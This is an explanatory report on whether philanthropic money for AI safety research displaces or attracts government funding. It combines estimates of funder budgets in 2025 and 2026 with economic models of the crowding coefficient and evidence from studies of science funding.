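# Does philanthropic funding of AI safety research displace government spending or attract it?

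## Who pays for AI safety research and what crowding means

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. It includes work on alignment, which means getting a system to do what its developers and users intend, and on control, which means safeguards that still work if a system is not aligned. It also includes trying to understand what happens inside neural networks and testing new models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. Philanthropists, governments and AI companies pay for this work. Philanthropists funded much of the early research, when the field was tiny. Total spending in 2017 was about $9 million, by one estimate. Philanthropic budgets are now growing very quickly.

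That growth could change how much governments spend. Officials may conclude that the field already has enough money and spend theirs elsewhere, which economists call crowding out. Or the donations may produce the researchers, results and political support that make a public programme possible, which is called crowding in.

### What each payer spends

The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million,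 went to a new research organisation called Resolution.

These figures cover AI safety only, and news stories often give a bigger number. Coefficient Giving expects to give away about $2 billion in 2026 across all causes, but roughly half of that is a one-off allocation to health charities, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. That allocation and the AI safety funding together already use up the $2 billion, leaving nothing for biosecurity or farm animals, which Coefficient Giving also funds. Part of the explanation may be that a commitment can cover more than one year's spending. For example, Coefficient Giving describes grants of $70 million over two years to the research lab Redwood Research and $68 million over three years to the data organisation Epoch AI.

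The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, needs the same care. Its chair, Bret Taylor, promised at least $1 billion over a year. As Taylor, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, sets out, that money is for curing diseases, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience", and the safety of AI models is one of three areas within the last of these, beside biosecurity and the effects of AI on children. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, guesses that about $250 million of the Foundation's 2026 giving will go to AI safety. Its figures for the larger funders, again for AI safety alone, are these:

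| Funder | Where the money comes from | 2025 ($m) | Expected 2026 ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Large donors whom it advises | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | A Swiss nonprofit's own funds | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn | 35 | 30 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
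| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | 0 | 20 |

Including a few smaller funds, the total is about $1.8 billion in 2026, up from about $550 million in 2025. The second digit of each total is uncertain.

Longview reached its figure by doubling six months of giving, and the figure counts some dollars twice because one funder gives through another. What counts as AI safety is also loosely defined. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025) estimated that philanthropy for climate risk, at $9–15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times as large as philanthropy for AI safety in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with $550 million a year later unless the two counts cover different things.

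Identifiable public funding is much smaller. For fiscal 2026, Congress appropriated $1.85 billion to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards. That includes $55 million for NIST's AI work, of which $10 million is for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main point of contact with AI companies on testing their models. Other federal agencies fund related university research, but there is no agreement on how much of it counts as AI safety.

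Britain has put in more. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests the most powerful models before their release. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises it an additional £120 million, or about $161 million. The Treasury announced this as a lump sum on top of the institute's existing money, whereas it gave a yearly rate for research on AI and jobs in the same package. The £120 million is therefore not AISI's annual budget, and comparing it with one year of philanthropy would overstate public funding. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, a grant programme of more than £27 million that includes contributions from companies, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. UKRI, the national research funder, has committed far more, £1.6 billion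 over four years, but to AI in general. Some of that will fund safety-related work, such as making AI systems explainable, but most of it should not be counted as safety funding.

The companies' own spending is the least certain of the three. A rough estimate from 2023 put it at $32 million a year, with a range of $19–54 million. The estimate multiplied the size of the safety teams at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller firm, Conjecture, by typical salaries, then doubled the result to cover overheads, which probably understated the cost of computing. It is now badly out of date, since it counted 164 employees at Anthropic, which now has 5,300 according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). If Anthropic's safety team had grown in proportion to its staff, it would cost between $200 million and $1 billion a year. It may not have grown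 at that rate, so this range is only an indication of scale.

### Why philanthropy may grow much further

Much of the expected new money is stock in AI companies. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, selling shares at $83 and reaching a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The shares closed their first day at $97.17 and had slipped to $87.64 by 23 November, as Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports. Three pools of charitable money depend on that price:

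- Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, worth about $74 billion at the 23 November price. It has announced no timetable for giving the money out.
- Employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which the company matches with up to three shares for each one pledged. The match would add roughly $53 billion at $95 a share.
- The seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company's filing describes these pledges as voluntary and revocable.

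The first two pools, including the match, were worth about $156 billion when the shares traded near $95, and about $144 billion a few days later. Little of this can be sold yet, because a lockup bars most holders from selling for up to 180 days and the co-founders for up to a year. Employees can also put shares in donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no annual payout requirement.

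Before the listing, Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees would give $37 billion a year. She put their philanthropic assets at roughly $370 billion and assumed that donors would pay out 10% a year. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, uses a similar number. Both inputs could be wrong by a lot. TNW notes that Ransohoff's model approaches $100 billion a year if valuations double and payout rates rise, and a fall in AI shares would reduce the estimate.

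None of these totals is a forecast for AI safety, because the donors' interests range from global health to animal welfare, and Anthropic's recent commitments include $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area. The closest thing to a projection for the field is in a Coefficient Giving recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, which describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over several years. That figure includes investments as well as gifts, and Coefficient Giving had a strong incentive to make the job sound large because it was recruiting. Even if only 5% of Ransohoff's $37 billion went to AI safety, the field would receive about $1.85 billion a year from that source, equal to the entire appropriation for NIST.

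### The crowding coefficient

The crowding coefficient, k, is the change in government dollars that one extra philanthropic dollar causes. If philanthropic spending rises by ΔP, government spending changes by kΔP, and total spending changes by

ΔP + kΔP = (1 + k)ΔP.

Suppose a government plans to spend $50 million on AI safety next year, and a foundation announces a gift of $100 million. If the government then cuts its spending by $20 million, to $30 million, the field gains $80 million, and k, the change in public spending per donated dollar, is −0.2. If the government instead raises its spending to $70 million, k is +0.2 and the field gains $120 million. At k = 0, the gift has no effect on public spending. At k = −1, full crowding out, every donated dollar replaces a public one and the field gains nothing.

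Crowding is measured against what the government would have spent without the gift, which may be quite different from what it spent last year. This matters a great deal in AI safety because public budgets are so small. Philanthropy of $1.8 billion can have displaced an equal sum of public money only if governments would otherwise be spending $1.8 billion more than they do, which is hard to believe when Congress gives CAISI $10 million. Milder crowding out is much easier to believe, and it would not show up as a cut. If CAISI would have had $100 million without the philanthropists, the missing $90 million is only 5% of $1.8 billion, a k of −0.05, but it leaves the agency with a tenth of the budget it might have had. Likewise, a k of +0.05 would give public bodies another $90 million, enough to transform a small one.

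Two related ideas are easy to confuse with k. The first is the reverse effect, in which government money leads private donors to give less. Much of the economics literature calls this "crowding out", and it can differ from k in size and even in sign. The second is additionality, which is whether a donated dollar is new to the field. If the donor would have spent that dollar on AI safety anyway, perhaps under another label, total philanthropy has not risen and there is no increase to multiply by k.

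### One project, one field, or all of science

The value of k also depends on how widely one looks. Take a laboratory for testing AI models that a public agency was about to support with $10 million. A foundation pays the $10 million instead. What happened to public spending depends on where the agency's money goes next:

| The agency's $10 million | k for the project | k for AI safety | k for all science |
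|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the laboratory anyway | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goes to another AI safety project | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Goes to another field of science | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Leaves the science budget | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A grantmaker who looks only at the laboratory would report full crowding out in three of the four cases, even though AI safety has lost nothing in one of those three. Looking only at the field can lead to the opposite mistake. If a foundation's offer persuades NIST to move $5 million into AI safety from its other measurement work, government spending on AI safety rises, which looks like crowding in, but the total science budget does not change. Whether that counts as a success depends on the value of the other work. The field is the level that matters for judging whether philanthropy helps AI safety, while a finance ministry has more reason to care about the whole budget.

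### Why rising budgets on both sides prove nothing

Philanthropic spending on AI safety is rising steeply, and Britain has just given AISI more money. These increases alone don't show crowding in, because alarming news about AI can raise both kinds of spending without either affecting the other.

There is good evidence that donors and governments are responding to the same developments in AI. Coefficient Giving says it is accelerating its funding because AI capabilities are progressing rapidly, AI systems can increasingly write software, and more experts believe that transformative AI could arrive within a few years. It also expects other donors to enter the field and wants organisations to be ready for them. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the British pledge followed security incidents during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models,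 which had put pressure on governments to act.

A little algebra shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose a piece of alarming news raises philanthropic spending by d dollars, and would raise government spending by b dollars if philanthropy stayed still. Philanthropy does not stay still, so government spending actually changes by b + kd. Anyone who divides the public increase by the philanthropic one gets

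(b + kd) / d = k + b/d.

If donors give $100 million in new donations (d), government spending would have risen by $60 million anyway (b), and each donated dollar reduces government spending by 20 cents (k = −0.2), then government spending rises by $40 million. An observer who compares that rise with the donations concludes that k is +0.4, when the donations actually displaced $20 million of public money.

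The opposite error is also possible. Berger told the news site Semafor, as TNW reports, that building guardrails for AI suits philanthropy because "it's not something where government is going to move as fast". If donors pick the areas that governments neglect, large gifts will coincide with small public budgets, which will look like crowding out even where the gifts displaced nothing.

Measuring k requires a change in philanthropy that was not caused by news about AI. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 produced such a change by shutting down a fund that had given about $32 million to AI safety projects earlier that year, but public programmes were probably too small then for any response to show. Anthropic's lockups may provide a better case because they release shares on dates that the company fixed in advance, although the value of those shares will still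 change with the same news that influences governments.

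## How a government budget should respond to private money in theory

Suppose a government wants $100 million of research on testing AI models and does not mind who pays. If a foundation pays for $30 million of it, the government needs to pay for only the other $70 million. In what economists call the neutrality result, a payer who cares only about total funding reduces its own spending by one dollar for every dollar that someone else adds, so k is −1. The result depends on strong assumptions, and when they fail, k can be close to zero or even positive.

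### The neutrality result

The first proofs covered how donors respond to governments. Warr (1982), in *Pareto optimal redistribution and private charity*, showed that when a government taxes donors to help the poor, the donors reduce their gifts by a dollar for every dollar transferred. The poor gain nothing until private giving falls to zero. Roberts (1984), in *A Positive Model of Private Charity and Public Transfers*, modeled charity and public transfers as determined at the same time. In that model, the government gives the poor more than altruistic taxpayers would like, and private charity disappears.

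Heutel (2009), in *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants*, reversed the argument by asking how a government responds when donors give first. In the model, each citizen's income goes to private consumption, taxes and gifts to a public good, and the government sets everyone's taxes to make citizens as well off as possible. A dollar of tax and a dollar of gift both move a dollar from the citizen's consumption to the public good. So if one citizen gives $1,000 more, the government can cut that citizen's tax by $1,000 and return everyone's consumption and the public good to their earlier levels. It can't do better, because any better arrangement would also have been possible before the gift, and the government would already have chosen it.

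No real tax system returns a gift to its donor in this way. A government would have to spread the saving across all taxpayers, who would then be slightly richer and might want slightly more of the public good, so it would cut its spending by a little less than a dollar for each dollar donated. This difference hardly matters for AI safety, because even if the US government could save the whole $1.8 billion that philanthropists may spend in 2026, each American would be only about $5 better off.

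Other assumptions matter more. For k to be −1, all of these must hold:

- Private and public dollars buy the same thing.
- The government gets nothing out of being the one that pays. Heutel found that a government that favours some citizens over others still cuts dollar for dollar. One that values its own spending, perhaps because contractors lobby for public contracts, may cut by less.
- The government was already spending at least as much as it now wants to cut. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, showed that small shifts of wealth between contributors leave the total unchanged, while larger ones change who contributes and so change the total.
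- There is only one public good. Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income*, noted that the proof does not extend directly to two or more, and AI safety covers several quite different kinds of work.
- The payers know each other's circumstances. In *Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods*, where people's incomes are private, crowding out can be less than, equal to or more than one for one.

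Economists soon doubted that ordinary donors fit this description. Bernheim (1986), in *On the Voluntary and Involuntary Provision of Public Goods*, argued that assuming people care about their own gifts only for the sake of the total has untenable implications. People also give for the "warm glow" of giving, or to look generous. Without these motives, charities would have little use for fundraisers, as Andreoni (2019) points out in *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*. Ministers presumably have similar motives for opening a research institute.

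The current split of AI safety funding is a more direct reason to doubt that neutrality holds there. In Heutel's model, when identical citizens and the government decide at the same time, the citizens give nothing. Each citizen considers only their own benefit from a gift, while the government counts the benefit to everyone, so the government wants to spend more than any citizen does and ends up paying for everything. In AI safety, however, philanthropists appear to spend far more than governments. This may be partly because the donors are extremely rich, so a gift is a small sacrifice for them. But governments probably also value the field less than the donors do, or don't regard philanthropic research as a replacement for their own.

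### A simple model of the response

A small model can include both of those possibilities. It is an illustration, and its numbers come from no real budget. Let P be philanthropic spending on AI safety and g government spending, both in millions of dollars. Officials choose g to maximise

A(P)·ln(g + αP) − c·g.

A is how much officials value the field, and it may depend on P. The logarithm, ln, makes each further dollar of research worth less than the one before. α is how well a philanthropic dollar substitutes for a public one. At α = 1 a foundation's grant does the job public money would have done, at 0.5 it does half as much, and at 0 it is no use to the government. The cost of public funds, c, is what officials give up elsewhere by spending one more dollar here. c is constant in the model because AI safety is such a small part of public spending that a few tens of millions make little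 difference to the rest.

Officials keep spending until one more dollar is worth only what it costs:

A(P) / (g + αP) = c.

Rearranging this gives

g = A(P)/c − αP,

and therefore

k = A′(P)/c − α,

where A′(P) is the rise in A that one more unit of philanthropy causes. A/c is the amount of research that officials want, and αP is the part of it that they think philanthropists have already paid for. The neutrality result is the special case in which α is 1 and philanthropy does nothing to A. Crowding in requires A′ to be larger than αc.

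Take c = 1, α = 0.5 and A = 60, and suppose philanthropists give $50 million to a field that previously had no private money:

| | A | Government spending ($m) | Total spending ($m) | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gift | 60 | 60 | 60 | |
| Gift leaves A unchanged | 60 | 35 | 85 | −0.5 |
| Gift raises A to 85 | 85 | 60 | 110 | 0 |
| Gift raises A to 100 | 100 | 75 | 125 | +0.3 |

In this example, the gift must raise officials' valuation of the field by more than 40% to keep the public budget unchanged. An increase that large is hard for a gift to produce, although less so in a field that officials had barely heard of.

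Whether a gift attracts or displaces public money also depends on the state of the public finances. If c is 2, as it might be during a round of spending cuts, the government spends only $30 million before the gift. The same gift, with the same rise in A from 60 to 100, then lowers public spending to $25 million, so k is −0.1.

Only a rise in A that the gift itself causes counts towards k, not one caused by alarming news about AI.

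### When the government spends nothing

A government can't spend less than zero, so g is A/c − αP or zero, whichever is larger. If A stays at 60 in the example, public spending reaches zero once philanthropy reaches $120 million. Gifts beyond that point don't change public spending, and k for each extra dollar is 0.

It would be easy to conclude that philanthropy is harmless to a public budget that does not exist yet. But it can still delay the budget or make it smaller. Suppose that officials gradually learn about AI, so that A is 20 in the first year and grows by 20 a year. Philanthropists spend $100 million every year, and c and α are 1 and 0.5 as before. Government spending, in millions of dollars, would be:

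| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without philanthropy | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 300 |
| With philanthropy | 0 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 90 |

With philanthropy, public spending never falls, but the programme starts two years later and is then $50 million a year smaller than it would be without philanthropy. Over the five years, $500 million of philanthropy displaces $210 million of public money, an average k of −0.42.

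The model probably exaggerates this effect. Its logarithm makes the first dollar of research extremely valuable, so the officials always spend something when there is no philanthropy. A real government may ignore a field until something brings it to ministers' attention. Until then there is no public money to displace, and the donors' work may be what gets ministers to notice the field.

### Large gifts as signals of quality

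Officials often can't judge whether a young field is worth funding. A foundation that has studied the field could tell them, but it has a reason to exaggerate because it benefits from any money the government adds.

Andreoni (2006), in *Leadership Giving in Charitable Fund-Raising*, shows how a donor in this position can be believable. A project may be worthless, fairly good or very good, and finding out which costs money. One donor, the leader, pays to find out and gives first. The others see the size of the gift and then decide what to give. A leader who has found a fairly good project would like the others to think it very good, because they would then give more. So a leader who has found a very good project must give so much that a leader with a fairly good one would not find it worthwhile to give the same amount. This is more than the leader would have given if everyone had known the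 project's quality from the start. The richest donor leads, because the extra giving is the smallest sacrifice for that donor.

In this model, the leader can't convince other donors more cheaply than by making a large gift. If the leader offers to pay for the other donors' own investigations, they do better to refuse, because staying uninformed forces the leader to prove the project's worth with a larger gift, which lets them give less. A subsidy to the leader may even backfire, because the leader's sacrifice makes the signal credible. Very rich donors may therefore find it harder to send a credible signal, since a gift that looks enormous to an official may be a small sacrifice for a billionaire.

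Vesterlund (2002), in *The informational value of sequential fundraising*, reached a related result by asking why charities announce their first gifts. If everyone already knows the charity's quality, an announcement either has no effect on the total raised or lowers it. The economist Hal Varian had shown that a first donor who can commit to giving only once will give little and leave the rest to the next donor. If the first donor can add more later, the total is the same with or without the announcement. An announcement can help when donors are unsure of the charity's quality, because the size of the gift reveals what a donor who paid to investigate found. A good charity can then raise more than it would have if everyone had known its quality from the start.

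The followers in both models are private donors. Heutel's 2009 paper includes a government, but the government already knows the quality of the public good, and citizens learn about it from the size of the government's contribution. A larger contribution makes citizens see less need for their own money, but it also makes them think better of the cause. An earlier version, *Crowding Out of Private Donations and Government Grants* (Heutel, 2007), considers a cause whose quality is either high or low. It finds that private giving rises if learning that the quality is high increases the total each citizen wants to contribute, through taxes and gifts together, by more than the tax has gone up.

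Heutel described the opposite case, in which donors know the quality and the government learns from them, as a straightforward extension so long as donors move first, but did not derive it. By symmetry, public spending should rise if the gift increases the amount of research officials want by more than the gift itself supplies. In the simple model, this means A′/c must exceed α. Private gifts can therefore attract government spending in theory, though Heutel's own estimates, from US charities, clearly supported only the signal from governments to donors.

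It is unclear whether philanthropists know more than governments about AI safety. Heutel assumed that governments know more because they make larger grants, which gives them more reason to investigate. By that reasoning, Coefficient Giving should now know more than the government, at least in the United States, since its $160 million grant to Resolution is 16 times CAISI's annual appropriation. But AISI tests powerful models before their release and may know things about them that no foundation does. AISI can learn from a foundation's grant that a research group is good, but the grant is less likely to change AISI's view of how dangerous the models are.

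A large private gift can also make officials think worse of a cause. In Heutel's model, if a larger public contribution lowered donors' opinion of the cause, they would cut their gifts both because the government was providing more of the money and because they thought the cause less worthwhile. Officials who see a huge private gift as evidence that AI safety is a rich person's hobby would likewise have both reasons to spend less.

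### Paying the fixed costs

Philanthropy can attract public money without changing anyone's opinion of the field. Some projects are useless below a certain size. If no single funder can cover the fixed costs of such a project, everyone may decline to give, because a gift achieves nothing if the project never opens. Andreoni explains that a few large early gifts can prevent this by assuring other funders that the project will go ahead.

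Suppose a laboratory for testing AI models would cost $40 million to build and $50 million to run, and a government thinks it is worth $70 million. At a total cost of $90 million, the government does not go ahead. The effect of a gift then depends on its size:

- A gift of $15 million leaves $75 million to pay. The government still refuses, and k is 0.
- A gift of $25 million leaves $65 million. The government pays it, and k is +2.6.
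- A gift of $40 million leaves $50 million. The government pays that too, but k is only +1.25.

Once the gift is large enough to persuade the government, each further dollar saves the government a dollar. A donor who knew the government's valuation would give slightly more than $20 million, but one who doesn't may give too little to open the laboratory or much more than necessary.

If the government had valued the laboratory at $100 million, it would have built it without help. A gift of $40 million would then have cut the government's bill from $90 million to $50 million, and k would have been −1. In either case, the donor would see a new laboratory built with $40 million of private money and $50 million of public money.

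Good experimental evidence supports the basic mechanism, though only among private donors. List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, asked 3,000 households to contribute to a university's capital campaign and varied how much of the goal the university had already raised. Increasing this share from 10% to 67% increased contributions nearly sixfold. Bracha, Menietti and Vesterlund (2011), in *Seeds to Succeed*, compared projects with and without fixed costs in the laboratory, and their results supported the theory when fixed costs were high enough. Neither result gives a value for k, because a household's decision about a gift is quite different from a legislature's decision about an appropriation. But the results suggest that early philanthropy is more likely to attract public money when it pays for something like a testing facility than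 when it adds one more grant to a field that already has many.

### Fixed budgets, rival ministries and donors who plan ahead

So far the government has been a single person who can spend as much as seems worthwhile. Most agencies have a fixed total. If NIST could move money freely, it would compare a dollar of AI research with a dollar of its other work. Give that other work a logarithmic value too, with weight D, and an agency with a total budget of B chooses g to maximise

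A·ln(g + αP) + D·ln(B − g).

With A constant, this gives k = −αD/(A + D). AI work receives about 3% of NIST's appropriation. If that share reflects how much the agency values the work, D/(A + D) is about 0.97 and k is about −0.97α, almost the same as before. But the money stays inside the agency, so k for NIST as a whole is 0.

Even this assumes the agency is free to choose. Congress set CAISI's $10 million, so the agency may be unable to cut that sum during the year, however much philanthropists give. Any crowding out would then have to come from Congress at the next appropriation, and a study of agency spending in the year of the gift could easily miss it.

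A finance ministry looking for savings has reason to treat a donated dollar as a full replacement for a public one (α = 1), while the ministry that runs the research has reason to argue that donors are paying for something different. The research ministry probably also values its own staff and programmes, which in Heutel's extension of the neutrality model can make the budget cut smaller than the gift. k may therefore depend on which ministry wins the argument. A research ministry might even turn down a gift if it expects the finance ministry to deduct the same amount from its next budget. The model also leaves out prices. If donors bid up researchers' wages, each public dollar buys less research.

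Donors can anticipate the government's response. If k is −0.5, adding a dollar to the field costs a donor $2, because half of every gift replaces public money. If k is +0.3, it costs about 77 cents. Heutel set out the equations for donors who move first and foresee the response, but could not derive further results without assuming a specific form for people's preferences. It seems clear, though, that such donors would look for work with a low α, which the government would not otherwise pay for, or wait until public money was already committed.

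Donors could also make their gifts conditional on public money, but a government that expects them to pay anyway has little reason to meet the condition. The Kresge Foundation, an American funder that often requires recipients to raise $2 for each dollar it gives, withdrew only 0.62% of the nearly $108 million it had pledged in such grants, according to its report for 2000, which Andreoni cites.

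Expected gifts may displace public money before anyone has made them. In Andreoni's 2006 model, donors who don't know each other's costs hold back in the hope that someone else will go first, and the project starts late. A government that expects large gifts has the same reason to delay. If A is 60 and α is 0.5, officials who expect $50 million of philanthropy next year will budget $35 million instead of $60 million. If the donors then change their minds, the field gets $35 million in total, less than if nobody had promised anything. The Anthropic co-founders' revocable pledges could have this effect before researchers receive any of the money.

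## What studies of science funding have measured

Nearly all econometric studies of research funding measure how government money affects private spending, not the reverse. Government money is easier to study because there is far more of it, agencies publish their grants, and politics sometimes changes the amount for reasons unrelated to the science.

These estimates can't be used as estimates of k. If a federal grant to a university attracts 30 cents of private money per dollar, that reflects how private funders choose between universities, and it is a poor guide to whether Congress would appropriate more for a field after a foundation had paid for part of it. The studies can still suggest whether the two kinds of money are close substitutes, in which case private funders should cut back when a government pays, or whether a grant works mainly as a signal of quality, in which case they should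 give more.

The effect of government spending on donations also makes k harder to measure. Suppose a government decides on its own to spend $100 million more on a field, and donors respond by giving $65 million more. Dividing the public increase by the private one would give a k of about +1.5, even though the donors had no influence on the government.

### Federal grants and university donors

At American research universities, an extra dollar of federal research funding raised private donations by 65 cents on average. It lowered them by 9 cents at universities whose highest degree is a master's, and by 45 cents at liberal arts colleges. These estimates come from comparing each institution with itself over time. The effects have the same signs when the estimates use only changes in federal funding caused by factors that don't directly affect donations. The effects probably differ by type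 of institution because federal agencies pay experts to review research proposals and donors do not. Alumni can therefore take a grant as evidence that a research university does good work. Donors to a liberal arts college probably care more about teaching, so they take a research grant mainly as a sign that the college needs less money.

Gannaway, Heutel and Price (2023), in *Research grants crowding out and crowding in donations to higher education*, studied every private gift to one large public university from 1938 to 2012. Grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US agency for basic research outside medicine, increased the number of gifts and reduced their average size. New donors responded differently from previous ones. One possible explanation is that a grant brings the university to the attention of people who then make small gifts, while some existing donors decide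 that it needs their money less. But Gannaway and colleagues found no such effects for grants from other federal agencies, several of which also use expert review. This makes it less likely that donors treat a federal grant as a mark of quality.

A survey suggests that British donors hardly react to public spending. Shah, Sussex and Hernandez-Villafuerte (2015), in *Government and charity funding of cancer research*, told 401 adults that the government spent £150 million a year on cancer research and asked them to imagine a cut to £50 million. Respondents divided £100 of their income tax between cancer charities and other medical charities, then said whether they would change their own donations. When the scenario had the government moving the £100 million to other diseases, respondents tended to make up for the cut rather than take it as a sign that cancer mattered less, but most answers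 barely changed between scenarios. The money was hypothetical, and respondents knew that Cancer Research UK had paid for the survey.

Shah and colleagues also had to tell people what the government spends, because they assumed nobody would know, and donors can't respond to a budget they don't know about. A finance ministry employs people to find out who else is paying for something, so k could be further from zero than the effect of government spending on ordinary donors' giving.

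### Federal grants and other research funders

Foundations and companies follow research budgets more closely than alumni do. In *Federal Life Sciences Funding and University R&D*, Blume-Kohout, Kumar and Sood estimated that each dollar of federal life sciences funding brings a university another 33 cents from private funders and state and local governments. The increase was larger at lower-ranked universities and at those that had received little funding before. They interpreted this pattern as evidence of signaling, since other funders learn more from a federal grant when the university is little known. In a later version of their work, they estimated 26 cents.

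The same researchers found that the relationship between federal and other funding depends on the period. The two rose together between 1998 and 2003, when Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. From 2004 to 2010 the pattern partly reversed, and at research-intensive universities the two became substitutes. Estimates from years of rapid growth may therefore not apply when budgets are cut.

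Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman (2016), in *The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding*, covered more fields and separated nonprofit funders from the rest. They followed 3,460 academic departments, or near equivalents, at 266 American universities from 2010 to 2014. A 1% increase in a department's federal funding was associated with 0.41% more from nonprofits, 0.47% more from industry and 0.22% more from state and local governments. Because federal money pays for 63% of academic research and nonprofits pay for 5% to 6%, an extra federal dollar was associated with only 3 or 4 cents more from nonprofits.

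The federal dollar may not have caused even those few cents, because a department that hires a brilliant researcher will win more from every funder at once. Lanahan and colleagues used earlier years' funding to reduce this problem, but they don't claim to have shown causation, and their results fail a standard statistical test of whether those earlier values can validly be used this way. About 30% of the nonprofit figures are zero, and the method replaces each zero with one dollar. A rise from nothing to $10,000 therefore counts as a ten-thousandfold increase, which gives small first grants a lot of weight.

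Federal funding showed no reliable overall effect on nonprofit funding in mathematics and computer science, the fields closest to most AI safety research. But among the departments that spent most on research, a 1% increase in federal funding was associated with a 1.06% increase in nonprofit funding. In the life sciences, by contrast, less-known universities gained more. Private funders may learn less from federal approval in computer science and simply fund the same few famous departments the government does.

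Diamond estimated in 1999 that each dollar of federal spending on basic research led to 62 cents of private funding. Lanahan and colleagues describe that private money as coming from industry, while Shah and colleagues describe the study as one about donors, so the estimate cannot safely be applied to philanthropy.

British charities fund enough medical research for their effect on company spending to be estimated separately from the government's. *Quantifying the economic impact of government and charity funding of medical research* (Sussex, Feng and colleagues, 2016) uses data on spending by government, charities and drug companies in ten disease areas from 1982 to 2012. In the long run, a 1% increase in government spending was associated with 0.66% more research spending by companies, and a 1% increase in charity spending with 0.21% more. Each extra pound of government and charity spending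 combined was associated with 83p to £1.07 more from companies, 44% of it within a year. This model is rare in treating philanthropy as a cause, but it estimates how companies respond, not governments. Companies can sell drugs that charitable research made possible, a return that governments don't get from adding to a charity's work.

### The Cato Institute's argument

Early and Kealey (2025) take the opposite view of public science in *Mission Lost*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They argue that NIH has slowed medical progress. They write that from 1960 its annual budget increases were five times as large as before, after inflation, while Americans' life expectancy rose less than half as fast. They blame a shift from research on particular diseases towards basic research chosen by scientists. They also argue that NIH displaces better private work, partly by employing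 scientists who would otherwise work on private projects and partly by leaving little money for theories of disease it does not favour.

Most of the estimates above are positive, but they should be negative if public money displaced private money on a large scale. The clearest exceptions are donations to colleges that do little research and the research-intensive universities after 2003, and neither comes close to a dollar lost for each dollar spent. Full displacement of philanthropy is even harder to believe given the amounts involved, because donors would have to be holding back several times what they give. Hujber, summarising figures from the Science Philanthropy Alliance, reports that the federal government gave $58.6 billion to research at universities and nonprofit institutions in 2023. Murray, in *Evaluating the Role of Science Philanthropy in American Research Universities*, put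 science philanthropy at those universities at about $7 billion a year roughly a decade earlier, including income from endowments.

Other parts of the argument are harder to test. The estimates describe modest changes in an existing federal budget, and nobody has observed the modern United States without NIH. They also measure spending rather than the number of scientists employed. If NIH has raised scientists' pay, drug companies could be spending more while employing fewer scientists than they otherwise would, and the British figures would not show the difference.

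The comparison with longevity is much weaker evidence. Many things changed around 1960, and much of the easiest progress, against infections that killed children, had already happened. More than 40% of NIH grants lead to research that private-sector patents cite, which is hard to reconcile with the description of the agency's work as largely marginal. On this evidence, public science probably does not displace private money as a general rule, though it could still displace private scientists.

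### How governments respond to another funder

The closest evidence on k comes from how governments respond to each other's spending. *Strategic Interaction among Governments in the Provision of a Global Public Good* (Kyle, Ridley and Zhang, 2018) examines how other funders responded when the US government spent more on research into infectious and parasitic diseases. The data cover 398 funders in 41 countries and 15 diseases, including HIV and malaria, from 2007 to 2014. The US government provided 59% of the funding.

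When American spending on a disease rises, other governments' spending tends to rise too, presumably because they are all reacting to the same outbreaks and discoveries. A simple comparison therefore gives the wrong answer about how American spending affects foreign spending. To isolate that effect, Kyle and colleagues used the membership of the congressional committees that set NIH's budget. NIH tends to get more money when more of the members come from states with large research universities, and there is no other reason for committee membership to affect foreign budgets. Using only the changes in American spending explained by committee membership, they found that a 10% increase led other governments to spend about 3% less on the same disease the following year. The reduction was about 2% when foundations and other nonprofits were included.

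By the study's own conversion into dollars, an extra American dollar adds 70 to 80 cents to the world total, which would be a k of −0.2 to −0.3 if the United States were a philanthropist. The conversion assumes that the United States pays for about half of the research. Using the American share in the study's data, 59%, the loss would be nearer 14 to 21 cents per dollar.

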